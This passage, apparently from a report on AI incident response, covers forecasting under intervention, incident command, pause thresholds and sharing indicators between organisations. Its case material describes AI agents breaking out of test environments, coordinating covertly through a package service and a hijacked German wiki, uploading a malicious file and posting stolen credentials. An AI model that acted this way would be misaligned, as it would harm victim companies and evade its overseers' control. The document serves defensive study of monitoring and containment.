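| Fraudsters moved elsewhere | About 40 per cent | Keep rising overall | Other products or other developers |

Staff create the planted accounts to imitate the old fraud method, so these accounts can show whether the detectors still catch that method, but not whether they catch a new one. Payment losses are a better check for new methods, though they take longer to appear. The developer should also record how many alerts staff reviewed each day, so that later readers can see whether the search effort changed.

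Epidemic data have a similar weakness. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer et al., 2024) notes that the definition of a reported case changed over time and differed between states, partly because of laboratory capacity and home testing. Unlike a virus, however, a fraudster or an AI agent might read public announcements and change its behaviour to avoid the next test.

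### When a warning prompts action

A good warning can look wrong afterwards if people act on it successfully. *Performative paternalism* describes how measures taken in response to pandemic models can make the models' predictions inaccurate. *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics* contrasts this with weather forecasting, where people's reactions have no measurable effect on the weather.

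In extreme cases, no unconditional forecast can be right. If officials always prevent a surge when one is forecast, but don't act otherwise, a forecast of a surge will be wrong. A forecast of no surge will also be wrong, because the surge will happen when nobody acts. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) shows that a pair of conditional forecasts avoids this problem. "A surge if officials don't act, and no surge if they do" is correct whichever choice they make.

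But only one forecast in such a pair can be checked against what happened. *Prediction under interventions* (2023) calls this the fundamental challenge in medicine, since a doctor who treats a patient can't see what would have happened under another treatment. This is why the first row of the developer's log has no score. It also means a team could exaggerate the danger of doing nothing without being caught, as long as somebody always acts.

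The forecast that can be compared with an outcome is still informative. The CDC defended its 2014 Ebola projections by saying that they assumed no new action, and people did act. But Shaman and colleagues made two sets of forecasts for Liberia that autumn, one assuming no change and one assuming that transmission would fall, and both were too high. The assumed improvement may have been too small, but the error is also a reason to consider other causes of the slowdown. *Exploring the contribution of exposure heterogeneity* examines one of them, that people differed greatly in how exposed they were to the disease. An epidemic can slow without any new intervention once it has passed through the most exposed people. Similarly, the fraudsters might have run out of stolen cards on Friday even without the block.

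A comparison group is the best way to find out whether the block reduced misuse. If the developer can't install the block everywhere at once, it can choose at random which half of the servers get it first. Suppose 16 of Friday's 22 accounts came through the unblocked half and 6 through the blocked half. Running out of cards would have reduced both numbers, so the difference suggests that the block cut misuse by about 60 per cent. If the block did nothing, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 5 per cent of the time. The comparison would exaggerate the benefit if fraudsters who met the block tried again through an unblocked server. If the harm is serious, such as wrong medical doses, responders shouldn't leave half the public exposed just to get a better estimate.

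Simulations let researchers observe what happens both with and without the condition in a conditional forecast. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) copies a simulated world, changes one thing in the copy, such as its system of government, and continues the simulation. In one small pilot, the AI model Opus 4.5 forecast much less accurately when researchers told it about a change of government than when they gave it a condition that changed nothing. It seems to have misjudged the effect of the change, and responders would need it to judge the effects of changes.

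### What COVID-19 forecasters found

The largest record of forecasts made during an emergency comes from the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up in April 2020. Teams sent it time-stamped forecasts every week, and the Hub combined them into a single forecast called an ensemble. The Hub had collected over 92 million predictions from 110 models by May 2022, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

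The ensemble was good at forecasting deaths. In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) compared forecasts made over 79 weeks with a baseline that repeated the latest weekly figure, with a range based on past changes. The ensemble's error was 39 per cent lower than the baseline's, and its 95 per cent ranges contained 90 per cent of the results. It was the only model to beat the baseline in every location. It made the single best forecast less often than any other model, but did well overall because it was seldom badly wrong, while individual models' forecasts varied from very good to very bad.

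Forecasts of cases were much less reliable. Lopez and colleagues found that only 7 of 22 models beat the baseline across the states and territories. In November 2020, as the winter wave began, the ensemble's 95 per cent ranges contained fewer than half of the reported case counts, even one week ahead. Reich, Tibshirani and colleagues (2021) reported repeated lapses in the longer-range forecasts of cases and hospital admissions, and the Hub temporarily suspended its longer-range case forecasts. CDC stopped posting case forecasts altogether in December 2021. In the last set it posted, the reported counts fell outside the 95 per cent range in most places at every forecast horizon.

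The forecasters struggled most when their forecasts were most needed. Models tended to predict too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. The most confident forecasts of growth in cases often came just as a wave was peaking. Evaluators elsewhere found similar problems. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* reports that the combined case forecasts failed to beat a simple assumption of no change three and four weeks ahead. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia’s pandemic response* reports that forecasters also struggled to predict when trends would turn and tended to predict peaks that were too high, although in the examples shown the true peaks still fell within the forecast ranges.

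Cramer and colleagues warn against scoring models only on the weeks around turning points, because this rewards a model that predicts a dramatic change every week and is occasionally right. A model can also have a good record because of when it submitted forecasts. The one case model that outperformed the Hub's ensemble on most measures stopped submitting in June 2021, just before the difficult Delta wave.

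The COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub had to score conditional forecasts on a large scale. Its teams projected months ahead under four sets of assumptions about factors such as vaccination and new variants. In *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) scored the models only on weeks when the assumptions had stayed close to reality, which were 31 per cent of the projected weeks. On average, an unexpected variant became dominant 22 weeks into a projection.

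This method distinguishes errors caused by wrong assumptions from errors caused by a wrong model, and the developer could use its log to do the same. Even with roughly correct assumptions, the combined projections correctly predicted whether the numbers would rise, stay flat or fall only 43 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent for random guessing. They predicted only 24 per cent of the increases. Howerton and colleagues also found cases where a scenario further from reality gave the more accurate projection, so some forecasts were right for the wrong reasons.

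### What transfers to AI incidents

Combining forecasts probably also helps in incident response, because responders can't know in advance which colleague will be right. Comparing forecasts with a simple baseline is probably useful too. On Friday, a forecast that repeated Thursday's first-evening count of 24 would have missed by 2, while the developer's two forecasts missed by 8 and 13. A single day's result may be luck, but a team whose model never beats a no-change forecast should stop using it.

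Responders should also widen their ranges when counts are changing fast, since the COVID-19 forecasters were most overconfident at those times. Where possible, responders should use early steps to forecast later ones. Deaths were easier to predict than cases partly because cases rose first. In the misuse example, the number of new accounts might help to predict next week's fraud losses, even if nothing predicts the number of new accounts.

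These error rates and time limits don't transfer to AI incidents. Cramer and colleagues had 556,050 predictions to score against public death counts. An AI incident might produce a dozen forecasts over three days, about an opponent who may react to the response. To learn whether their forecasts are calibrated, developers would have to pool logs from many incidents, which would require a common format. *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* describes shared software that now does this for epidemics, and suggests that the COVID-19 hub could have started earlier if the software had existed. Developers would also need someone outside the response team to record the results, because in many incidents only the company making the forecast will be able to count what happened.

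## Updating the account and deciding when to act

People fixing a system rarely have time to update the written account of the incident. Google's *Managing Incidents* describes a fictional engineer, Mary, who is trying to revive a failing service while managers demand explanations. A colleague she has never spoken to makes a change without telling her, and the remaining servers crash. Everyone is doing their job as they see it, but nobody is responsible for tracking what the others are doing.

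### Who keeps the account

In the Incident Command System, the situation unit does this job. *Overview of Situation Unit* (2012), part of a US training course for heads of planning sections, describes a unit that collects reports, checks them for completeness, accuracy and relevance, and displays the current status. The unit also predicts at regular intervals how the incident will develop and prepares alternative strategies for the commander. FEMA, the US emergency management agency, teaches operations staff to keep the unit informed as crews report their progress. The unit can also send out its own observers, so it doesn't depend entirely on what busy crews remember to report.

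The course suggests putting a table where operations staff have to pass it at the end of a shift, so the unit can interview them. An AI response team could get much the same benefit from a ten-minute call with each engineer going off duty.

Google adapted the Incident Command System for software failures. An incident commander assigns the work, an operations lead directs the repair, a communications lead sends updates, and a planning lead handles longer-term matters such as shift changes. Only the operations team may change the system. Google says the commander's most important responsibility is to keep a live incident document, ideally one that several people can edit at once. The document can be messy, but the most important facts should be at the top.

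The commander may be too busy for this. Google's *Incident Response* describes a morning when customers in Europe could not create new computing clusters. The engineer who received the first alert at 6:41 declared an incident 25 minutes later and took command, but she was also helping look for the fault. By 9:10 a dozen people were in the chat channel, some investigating without coordination, and they had found neither a cause nor a fix. A more experienced colleague then took command and assigned formal roles. The team found a plausible cause at 9:56 and ended the failure at 12:11.

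In an AI incident of any size, it seems better for one person to keep the account and another to command the response. When agents have acted without authority, someone has to read transcripts, test rival explanations and write forecasts, and a commander who does all that will probably neglect the response. An ordinary outage requires less of this work because an error graph quickly shows whether a repair has worked.

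Facts often get lost during handovers. Google tells the outgoing commander to brief the successor by phone or video, state explicitly that the successor is now in command, and stay on the call until the successor confirms it. PagerDuty, which makes alerting software, changed commanders every four hours during a ten-hour incident in 2017, which let people rest and brought in new ideas.

Hospitals provide some evidence that a fixed handover format helps. *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) describes a programme that trained junior doctors at nine hospitals to hand over patients in a set order: how ill the patient is, a summary, a list of actions, what might go wrong, and a repetition of all this by the doctor taking over. Medical errors fell by 23 per cent after the training, but this was a before-and-after comparison,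 so something else may have contributed. The last two steps would be especially useful in an AI incident, because a successor who repeats the account aloud is more likely to notice that an explanation is only a guess.

### A situation report

A situation report is a dated summary of what responders know and don't know, what has changed, and what they expect. In this invented example, a developer is testing 200 copies of a coding agent in an environment that should have no internet access. At 13:10 a network monitor reports that one copy has tried to reach an outside address.

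| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Report | No. 2, Tuesday, 14:00 UTC. Replaces No. 1 (13:30) |
| In charge | Commander: Amara until 18:00, then Tomas. Account: Lin |
| Summary | One agent tried to reach the internet. We have no sign that it succeeded. The other 199 copies are still running |
| Known | Copy 131 made 14 attempts between 12:52 and 13:06. The firewall log shows that it blocked all 14 |
| Not known | Whether any copy has used a route that the firewall doesn't log. Nobody has checked the package server |
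| Changed since No. 1 | The count rose from 9 to 14 because log entries arrived late. A researcher told us that she saw a similar attempt on Friday |
| Explanations | Blocked attempts and nothing more: 85%. A working route out that we can't see: 10%. Something else: 5% |
| Done | Stopped copy 131 at 13:22 and saved its transcript |
| Expected | If the test continues, there is a 70% chance that another copy tries by 15:00. If Lin's team starts now, there is an 80% chance that it finishes checking the package server by 15:00 |
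| Decision needed | By 14:15, Amara decides whether to pause the other copies |
| Conditions for ending the incident | We know why copy 131 tried, we have checked every route out, and a planted test connection sets off an alarm |
| Next report | 14:30, or at once if a trigger occurs |

Several of these parts come from O'Reilly's *Example Incident State Document*, an appendix to Google's book on running software. The sample names the current and next commanders, lists the conditions for ending the incident and puts the newest events first. It has no place for rival explanations, unknowns or forecasts. That is reasonable for a search service overloaded for a known reason, but it leaves out much of what AI responders need.

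The row on ending the incident may prevent the most serious mistakes. In May 2017 a Google engineer noticed that a new version of the Google Home speaker's software was requesting data far too often, and stopped the release at 25 per cent of users. The team blamed a known bug, got a higher limit for the servers and restarted the release. By the weekend of 3 June it had reached everyone, and half of users' requests failed. Google counts three times when a fix stopped the harm before anyone understood the cause, and concludes that the release should have waited after the first. OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July 2026 after a similar fix. If the written conditions for ending an incident include knowing the cause, someone has to argue openly for restarting before the cause is known.

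### How often to revise it

According to *Planning Cycle* (2012), from the same US course, an operational period (the interval between revisions of the plan) usually lasts 12 or 24 hours in the largest incidents, two to four hours when hazardous materials are involved, and several days when the situation is fairly stable. When setting the length, the commander also considers safety, how long the assigned tasks will take and whether fresh staff are available.

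Responders to an AI incident can use the rate of harm to set a starting interval between reviews. If harm builds up steadily, they divide the extra harm they will accept between reviews by the harm per hour. The retailer with the faulty refund agent was losing about £2,300 an hour. If it wants to review the response before it loses another £2,000, it needs an update about every 50 minutes.

If harm is growing by a constant factor, the interval should depend on the doubling time. To let the level grow by no more than a share *g* between updates, when it doubles every *D* hours, the interval is:

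T = D × log₂(1 + g)

With a doubling time of two hours and a limit of 25 per cent growth between updates, the interval is 2 × 0.32 hours, or about 39 minutes. The misuse accounts in the earlier example doubled in just under two days, so the same limit gives about 15 hours, and two updates a day would be enough.

An update every half hour adds little if the important logs arrive once an hour. If the formula gives ten minutes and a report takes twenty minutes to write, people are too slow to control the incident through reports and need an automatic stop. A full planning cycle is slower still, with five milestones and a tactics meeting that usually takes place one to three hours before the planning meeting. *Planning Cycle* warns against "slavishly following" the process, and a fast AI incident may leave time for only a five-minute call and a new situation report.

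O'Reilly's sample requires a new status at least every four hours. Four hours is a sensible upper limit during an active incident, but it would have been too long on 19 July, when agents were reading OpenAI's stored secrets.

Some events should force an update before the next one is due:

- A result falls outside the range the team forecast.
- A containment measure fails, or a system listed as stopped turns out to be running.
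- Evidence appears of another victim, another model or communication between agents.
- Someone disproves an assumption that the current plan depends on.
- A monitor goes silent, or records show signs of tampering.
- Someone proposes to restart a system.

A silent monitor is easy to miss because it produces no alert. A team can notice one by having each monitor send a regular signal and treating a missing signal as a finding.

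### Getting weak signals to security staff

Researchers and security staff can judge the same event very differently. A researcher who sees agents leaving notes for one another may regard it as one more odd trick in training, and a security analyst who might recognise it as a breach of isolation may never hear about it. The May sighting of OpenAI's message board never reached the leaders of the July response. OpenAI now acknowledges that agents' behaviour doesn't always fit its usual categories of safety and security incidents.

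A developer could handle this with a shared log and a three-question form. The person reporting would state what the agent did, which control should have stopped it and whether the agent is still running. Any report of a failed control would go to the security team within the hour, and the rest could wait until the next working day. A named person would reply with a decision and a reason, since people stop reporting when nobody answers. If 40 reports arrive each week, assessing them at ten minutes each would take less than seven hours.

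Many of these reports will look harmless on their own, so responders should search the log whenever a new alert arrives. If OpenAI's responders had searched such a log for the package service's name on 5 July, they could have found both the May sighting and the June alert.

Researchers also need to know that reporting won't get them into trouble. NASA has collected confidential safety reports from US aviation since 1976. It removes names, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations if the person reports them within ten days. A developer could similarly promise not to punish a researcher whose badly configured test caused the problem.

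Security staff then need a rule for when to treat a signal as an incident. Google declares an incident if fixing the problem needs a second team, if customers can see the problem, or if it remains unsolved after an hour of concentrated analysis. The alert of 27 June probably met the first condition, because on-call staff had traced it to an evaluation that other people ran. Declaring an incident would have put a commander in charge and created a document that the July leaders could have read, without requiring staff to stop the test.

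### When a pause is worth its cost

In the invented report, Amara has until 14:15 to decide whether to pause the test. Suppose a pause costs $0.2 million, an unchecked intrusion would cost $5 million, and a pause now would avert 80 per cent of that loss. If *p* is the probability that agents have a working route out, a pause pays when:

p × 0.8 × 5 > 0.2, or p > 0.2 ÷ 4 = 0.05

The team's estimate is 10 per cent, which is above the 5 per cent threshold, so Amara should prefer a pause to carrying on.

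The threshold depends heavily on whose losses she counts. If $4 million of the $5 million loss would fall on other companies and she ignored that share, the threshold would rise to 25 per cent and she would let the test run. This is a danger because a developer decides whether to stop its own test, while outsiders may suffer much of the damage. The chance of a much worse outcome lowers the threshold. If one real intrusion in a hundred cost $500 million instead of $5 million, the average loss would nearly double and the threshold would fall to 2.5 per cent.

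Amara can also wait for evidence. Suppose the $0.2 million pause lasts 20 hours and costs $10,000 an hour. A one-hour check of the logs would raise an alarm in 90 per cent of real intrusions and 10 per cent of harmless cases. If the agents keep running during that hour, a later pause would avert only 60 per cent of the loss. The table gives the average cost of each choice in thousands of dollars, with the cheapest in bold.

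| Choice | p = 0.5% | p = 3% | p = 10% | p = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on without a check | **25** | 150 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Check while the test runs, then pause if the check raises an alarm | 32 | 94 | 266 | 1,004 |
| Pause for an hour and check, then resume unless the check raises an alarm | 37 | **76** | **184** | 650 |
| Pause for 20 hours at once | 205 | 230 | 300 | **600** |

For the one-hour pause at 10 per cent, the calculation in millions is:

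0.01 + 0.1 × [0.9 × (1 + 0.19) + 0.1 × 5] + 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.19 ≈ 0.184

The first term is the cost of the hour's pause. The second covers real intrusions, which still cost $1 million plus the cost of the rest of the pause if the check detects them, and $5 million if it doesn't. The third is the cost of staying paused after a false alarm.

On these numbers, a one-hour pause is the best choice whenever the probability is between about 1 and 31 per cent. It's worth waiting for evidence, but it's usually better to stop the agents in the meantime. This result depends on short pauses being cheap. If restarting the test cost $150,000 no matter how short the pause, and the remaining $50,000 were spread over the 20 hours, then at a probability of 10 per cent it would be cheapest to check while the test ran. Developers therefore have a good reason to build tests they can pause and resume without losing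 work.

Needless pauses may have a further cost if they make staff slower to believe the next alarm. Suppose each one makes staff one percentage point less likely to act on the next real intrusion. Acting is worth $4 million, so the lost trust costs *f* = $40,000. Returning to the simple choice between a full pause and carrying on, the threshold becomes:

p > (0.2 + f) ÷ (4 + f)

With *f* in millions, this gives 5.9 per cent instead of 5. If each needless pause reduced the chance of action by ten points, the threshold would be 13.6 per cent.

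Studies of tornado warnings differ on how large this effect is. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) found more deaths where a larger share of warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent. In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found that their beliefs about false alarms did not track the real rates in their counties. The researchers concluded that worries about complacency may be overblown. Unlike residents who overestimate how accurate warnings are, on-call engineers learn how nearly every alarm turned out, so Simmons and Sutter's more pessimistic findings probably apply to them. A developer can check by measuring whether its staff respond more slowly after a run of false alarms.

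### OpenAI's rules after July 2026

OpenAI has connected its reasoning monitors to a system that notifies security and research staff. OpenAI aims to notify them within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages on-call staff at any hour, and they may end the experiment. If the paged teams cannot "conclusively determine" within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

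The rule puts the burden of proof on continuing rather than pausing. This fits the worked example, in which a short pause is worthwhile at a probability of about 1 per cent. It is also a clear improvement on the practice on 27 June, when on-call staff could let the test run without showing that it was safe.

OpenAI is still building software to end an evaluation when nobody answers a page, and tools to stop every run of a certain type at once. It is also developing a severity scale for model behaviour and security signals, with unauthorised coordination between agents as one example. A new protocol will define who may pause activity, isolate systems, tell affected parties and approve a restart. The power to approve a restart is especially important given how the restart on 7 July turned out.

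OpenAI describes the 30-minute pause as part of its reasoning monitoring, but the alert of 27 June came from a network tool. Until the severity scale is ready, it's unclear whether the pause rule would cover a similar alert. The June alert wasn't a false positive, because staff correctly traced it to real activity and then judged that activity tolerable. A strict reading of the rule would have required them to pause, but a tired responder could easily call an alert "false" when it only seems harmless. A better test would be whether staff can show that every affected control still works.

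Thirty minutes to notify and thirty more to decide would also be too slow for some steps in the July attack. According to OpenAI's log, an agent uploaded a malicious file to Hugging Face at 04:35 UTC on 11 July. Hugging Face's systems returned confidential data at 04:38, and live credentials were on the agents' message board by 05:04, 29 minutes after the upload. A pause an hour after the upload would have come too late to protect those credentials, and only an automatic block would help against the fastest steps. The pause would still have come long before the agents gained control of whole clusters.

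OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the breach is an untested counterfactual, and it doesn't cover how staff would have responded. Someone would have had to answer the page, understand it, decide to pause, and stop every affected run. If the page and each of those four steps worked 90 per cent of the time, independently, all five would work only 59 per cent of the time.

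OpenAI doesn't say how many other pages the same monitor would have sent that week. A monitor that pages staff constantly would also have paged them a day before the breach, and by then they might have stopped reading the pages. A fair test would freeze the monitor, run it on several weeks of records that include the incident, and give the resulting alerts to responders who don't know which one matters. The responders should be new to the case, which may be hard to arrange after so much publicity.

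Other developers have published less specific rules. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to writing procedures for pausing training, for security incidents involving model weights and for severe jailbreaks, and to running exercises on them, but it gave no time limits. In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, xAI said it might temporarily shut a system down completely if letting it run would materially and unjustifiably increase the likelihood of a catastrophe. It didn't say how sure staff must be that this condition is met or how long they may take to decide. Somani and colleagues found in July 2025 that published industry frameworks did not yet share a consistent approach to escalation. OpenAI's half-hour is therefore unusually concrete, though other developers may have stricter rules that they keep private.

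### Criticism of incident command and shared displays

Disaster researchers have long doubted that incident command works as widely as its supporters claim. *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS* (Buck, Trainor and Aguirre, 2006) examined how US search-and-rescue teams used the system in nine disasters. It concluded that the system works best when its users already form a community, when the demands are routine for them and when few new groups or practices emerge during the response. AI incidents often meet none of these conditions. In the OpenAI and Hugging Face response, the companies had never worked together on such a case, the attacker was of an unfamiliar kind and outside researchers arrived weeks later.

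Bigley and Roberts (2001) give the best reply to this criticism in *The Incident Command System*, a study of a county fire department. They found that commanders constantly added, dropped and reassigned roles as a fire changed, and that firefighters could improvise within limits everyone understood. The system was more flexible than it looks on an organisation chart. However, the firefighters were a trained community doing familiar work, so these findings don't really contradict the criticism.

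Google's cases show why control helps and why it shouldn't be too tight. In Mary's story, an uncoordinated change made the failure much worse. But in the real cluster failure, an engineer working outside the two planned repairs had a better idea, contacted the team that ran the relevant service and reported what he found to the shared channel, which led to the fix about 40 minutes later. AI responders could likewise separate investigation from changes, letting anyone investigate a copy of the evidence while only the operations team changes live systems. Google chose these examples itself, so they illustrate the value of this separation more than they prove it.

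Wolbers and Boersma (2013), in *The Common Operational Picture as Collective Sensemaking*, also criticise how people treat the common operational picture, a display of the facts that several teams or organisations share. They object to treating it as a warehouse that everyone fills with information and draws from. People in different professions attach different meanings to the same fact, so sharing it doesn't ensure that they understand each other, and they need to discuss what it means for each of them.

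Even an accurate shared display needs a conversation around it, because specialists can read the same fact differently. If OpenAI had put "agents are using the package service to exchange notes" on a shared display in June, researchers might have read it as reward hacking and security staff as a failed control. The display would still have been necessary, since the July leaders could hardly have discussed the message board without knowing that it existed. *Overview of Situation Unit* anticipates part of the problem by telling staff to check whether the people viewing a display understand it. An AI team could ask each specialist to add a line on what a new fact means for their own work.

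A shared display can also spread one mistake to everyone. This might have happened in late July with a report that a whole family of models had stopped. Each entry should therefore list its source and when someone last checked it.

### Exercises and measures

AI security experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked incident response frameworks and playbooks third for cost-effectiveness, although the topic was not among their ten most important priorities. Somani and colleagues recommend that developers write clear escalation protocols and practise them regularly.

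AI incident exercises have produced little public evidence about how well people would perform in a real incident. In June 2024, CISA brought more than 50 experts from government and industry to a Microsoft office in Virginia for a four-hour simulation of a cybersecurity incident involving an AI system. About 150 people took part in a second exercise that September at Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI models. The exercises apparently exposed a need for clearer ways to share information, and CISA used the discussions to write a playbook for sharing information about AI security incidents, released in January 2025. CISA did not publish how long participants took to recognise the problem or whether they chose the right response.

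Software companies have more practice. PagerDuty deliberately breaks parts of its own system every week and puts a trainee in command of the repair. Because these drills lack the urgency of a real emergency, staff also play a video game in which they talk each other through defusing a bomb before time runs out. Google builds drills from old incidents and considers the review after each drill the most valuable part.

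An AI developer could build a demanding exercise from the events of June 2026, with the names changed. Responders would receive a network-scanning alert that they could trace to a running test. The log of researchers' reports would contain a month-old note about agents exchanging messages, but nobody would mention it. Halfway through, a new commander would take over. The organisers would watch whether anyone finds the note, whether the test stops within the time limit and whether the new commander learns about the message board. In some exercises the alert should turn out to be harmless, so that staff don't learn that pausing is always right.

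The same measures can serve for exercises and real incidents. OpenAI's published dates are detailed enough to calculate several of them:

| Measure | Example from 2026 | How a team could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Time from first sighting to a declared security incident | About 40 days, from 26 May to 5 July | Declare everything |
| Time from an alert to the first stop | 5 hours 34 minutes on 19 July | Stop everything |
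| Time that an important false statement stays in the account | 6 days, from 23 to 29 July | Avoid firm statements |
| Share of key facts that survive a handover | Not published | Hand over a huge file |
| Share of pauses that proved needless | Not published | Pause only when certain |

Teams should pair each measure with a second one that would reveal gaming of the first. A team that reports how fast it stops systems should also report how many stops were needless. A team that rarely makes false statements should also show that its forecasts score better than a simple baseline. Teams should avoid using time to closure as their main measure, because closing an incident early would improve that number even if the cause remained.

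Hindsight can also make good pauses look like mistakes. If Amara pauses every time the probability is 10 per cent, about nine pauses in ten will turn out to be needless, even though, on the numbers above, every pause was the right decision. A manager who criticises her for the needless ones will teach her to wait for certainty. To prevent this, the team can record the estimated probability and the threshold beside each decision before anyone knows the outcome.

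## Exchanging information with other organisations and the public

A response team can't tell from its own records alone whether an agent that left its test environment has broken into another company. It has to compare evidence with other organisations quickly and without leaking sensitive information. On 20 July, OpenAI and Hugging Face discovered almost by accident that their evidence matched, through a message about replacing credentials. Other responders could search for such matches deliberately.

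### Comparing identifiers

The most useful identifiers are ones that unrelated attackers would be unlikely to share.

| What to compare | How much a match suggests one incident | How it can mislead | What to send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal hostname | Very strongly, because few outsiders know it | An attacker could plant it | The name, to a confirmed contact |
| Storage account | Strongly | Unrelated attackers may use the same public service | The account name, without the contents |
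| Hash of an unusual file | Strongly, if someone wrote the file for this attack | Many attackers use the same common tools | The hash |
| Stolen credential | Moderately | Thieves resell credentials | The credential's ID number or a coded version, never the secret |
| Network address | Weakly to moderately | Cloud customers share and reuse addresses | The address, with exact times in UTC |
| Names and wording that agents use | Weakly | Copies of one model may write alike in unrelated runs | A short excerpt without personal details |
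| Start and end times | Weakly | Many incidents overlap | Times in UTC, with a margin of error |

A match on network addresses can easily be a coincidence. Suppose two companies list *n*₁ and *n*₂ attacking addresses, and unrelated attackers picked them at random from a pool of *N*. The number of matches to expect by chance is:

matches = n₁ × n₂ ÷ N

If each company lists 40 addresses from a cloud provider that has 100,000, they should expect 0.016 matches by chance, so even one would be surprising. If the attackers hid behind a privacy service with only 2,000 addresses, the companies should expect 0.8 matches by chance, and more than half the time they would find at least one.

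Outside researchers had to rely on weaker identifiers in August 2026, when they found that AI agents had turned DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers, into a message board. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter) reports that about half the accounts had names that suggested OpenAI. Much of the traffic came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses, and OpenAI employees visited the site repeatedly afterwards. Anyone can choose a name like "OpenAIResearcher", and Azure has many customers, so the visits were better evidence. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the agents stopped abruptly after those visits, which strengthened the link to OpenAI. Taken together, the evidence was good, and OpenAI confirmed the link the day after Reuters published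 the story.

Careless matching of reports can merge separate incidents or count one incident several times. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs an AI incident monitor with AI-generated summaries. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) combines the wiki takeover with the attack on Hugging Face, although OpenAI describes them as unrelated. The takeover began in May 2026, but OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) lists it again and dates it to May 2023, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates it to spring 2024. A forecaster who used these entries to estimate how often such incidents happen would count one takeover three times.

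### Sharing identifiers safely

Sharing raw lists can cause a second leak. A list of addresses may identify innocent customers, and if someone emails a live credential, anyone who can read the recipient's mailbox can use it.

Two companies can avoid much of this risk by comparing keyed hashes. They agree on a secret key by telephone, then each computes a short code from the key and every item on its list, and they exchange only the codes. An item on both lists produces the same code. Without the key, an outsider could easily reverse the hash of a network address, because the older, still common type of address has only about 4.3 billion possible values and a modern graphics card can try them all in seconds. The companies also have to write their items in the same format, since one stray capital letter changes the code.

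Keyed hashes don't protect the data from the other company, which has the key and can use it to test guesses against the hashes. For patients' names or customers' email addresses, it is better to send nothing until technical identifiers have matched, or to let a neutral third party make the comparison.

Anyone who finds a live credential should immediately tell its owner which account or key number to cancel and when they found it. The owner needs to cancel the credential whether or not the incidents match.

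Many companies list a security contact on their website in a standard file called security.txt. If the incident may still be under way, responders should also telephone the on-call security team, copy in the national cyber agency and ask for a named person to reply within the hour. Recipients also get hoaxes, so the sender should give a telephone number that recipients can check on the sender's official website. Security teams use standard labels called the Traffic Light Protocol to show how widely a message may be shared, from red (only the people addressed) to clear (anyone).

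### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum separates three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments, mainly to prevent future harm. Incident reporting is a company's formal notice to an authority about an event that meets a set definition, usually because a law requires it. Incident response is the work of containing the harm and recovering from it. Matching two incidents is part of response, but it goes much faster if the people involved know each other from earlier information sharing.

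The Forum's members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. It covers weaknesses in models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving detection or preparing response plans. The Forum argues that this narrow scope makes the exchange more efficient and useful, which gives companies a reason to keep taking part. But the agreement has so far covered only Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so OpenAI could not use it to share information with Hugging Face.

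The agreement seems better suited to early warnings. The Forum recommends voluntary sharing for near misses and odd signals that fall below the threshold for a formal report. The message board that OpenAI staff saw in late May would have been a good candidate. Wijk and colleagues note that other companies' agents have also improvised such boards, so a warning in May could have helped several developers. The Forum cautions that companies will share less if sharing something automatically requires them to report it to a regulator.

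A report to a regulator often comes too late to help responders. OpenAI recognised on 20 July that it had played a part in that month's attack. A five-day deadline starting then would have expired on 25 July, 12 days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. The report would also go to an authority that may have no duty to warn the victim and no staff to help. The Forum similarly warns that a power to receive reports doesn't create the capacity to act on them. A regulator also needs to know why an event qualifies under the law, whereas a victim needs the hostname and the time.

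### Reporting duties as of December 2026

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Required content | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (applies since August 2025) | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk: death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Relevant information and possible corrective measures | No timetable |
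| EU code of practice for general-purpose models (voluntary) | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | After the company learns that its model was involved: 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The same | Dates, harm, victims, chain of events, model involved, and the company's response so far | At least every four weeks until resolved; a final report within 60 days after that |
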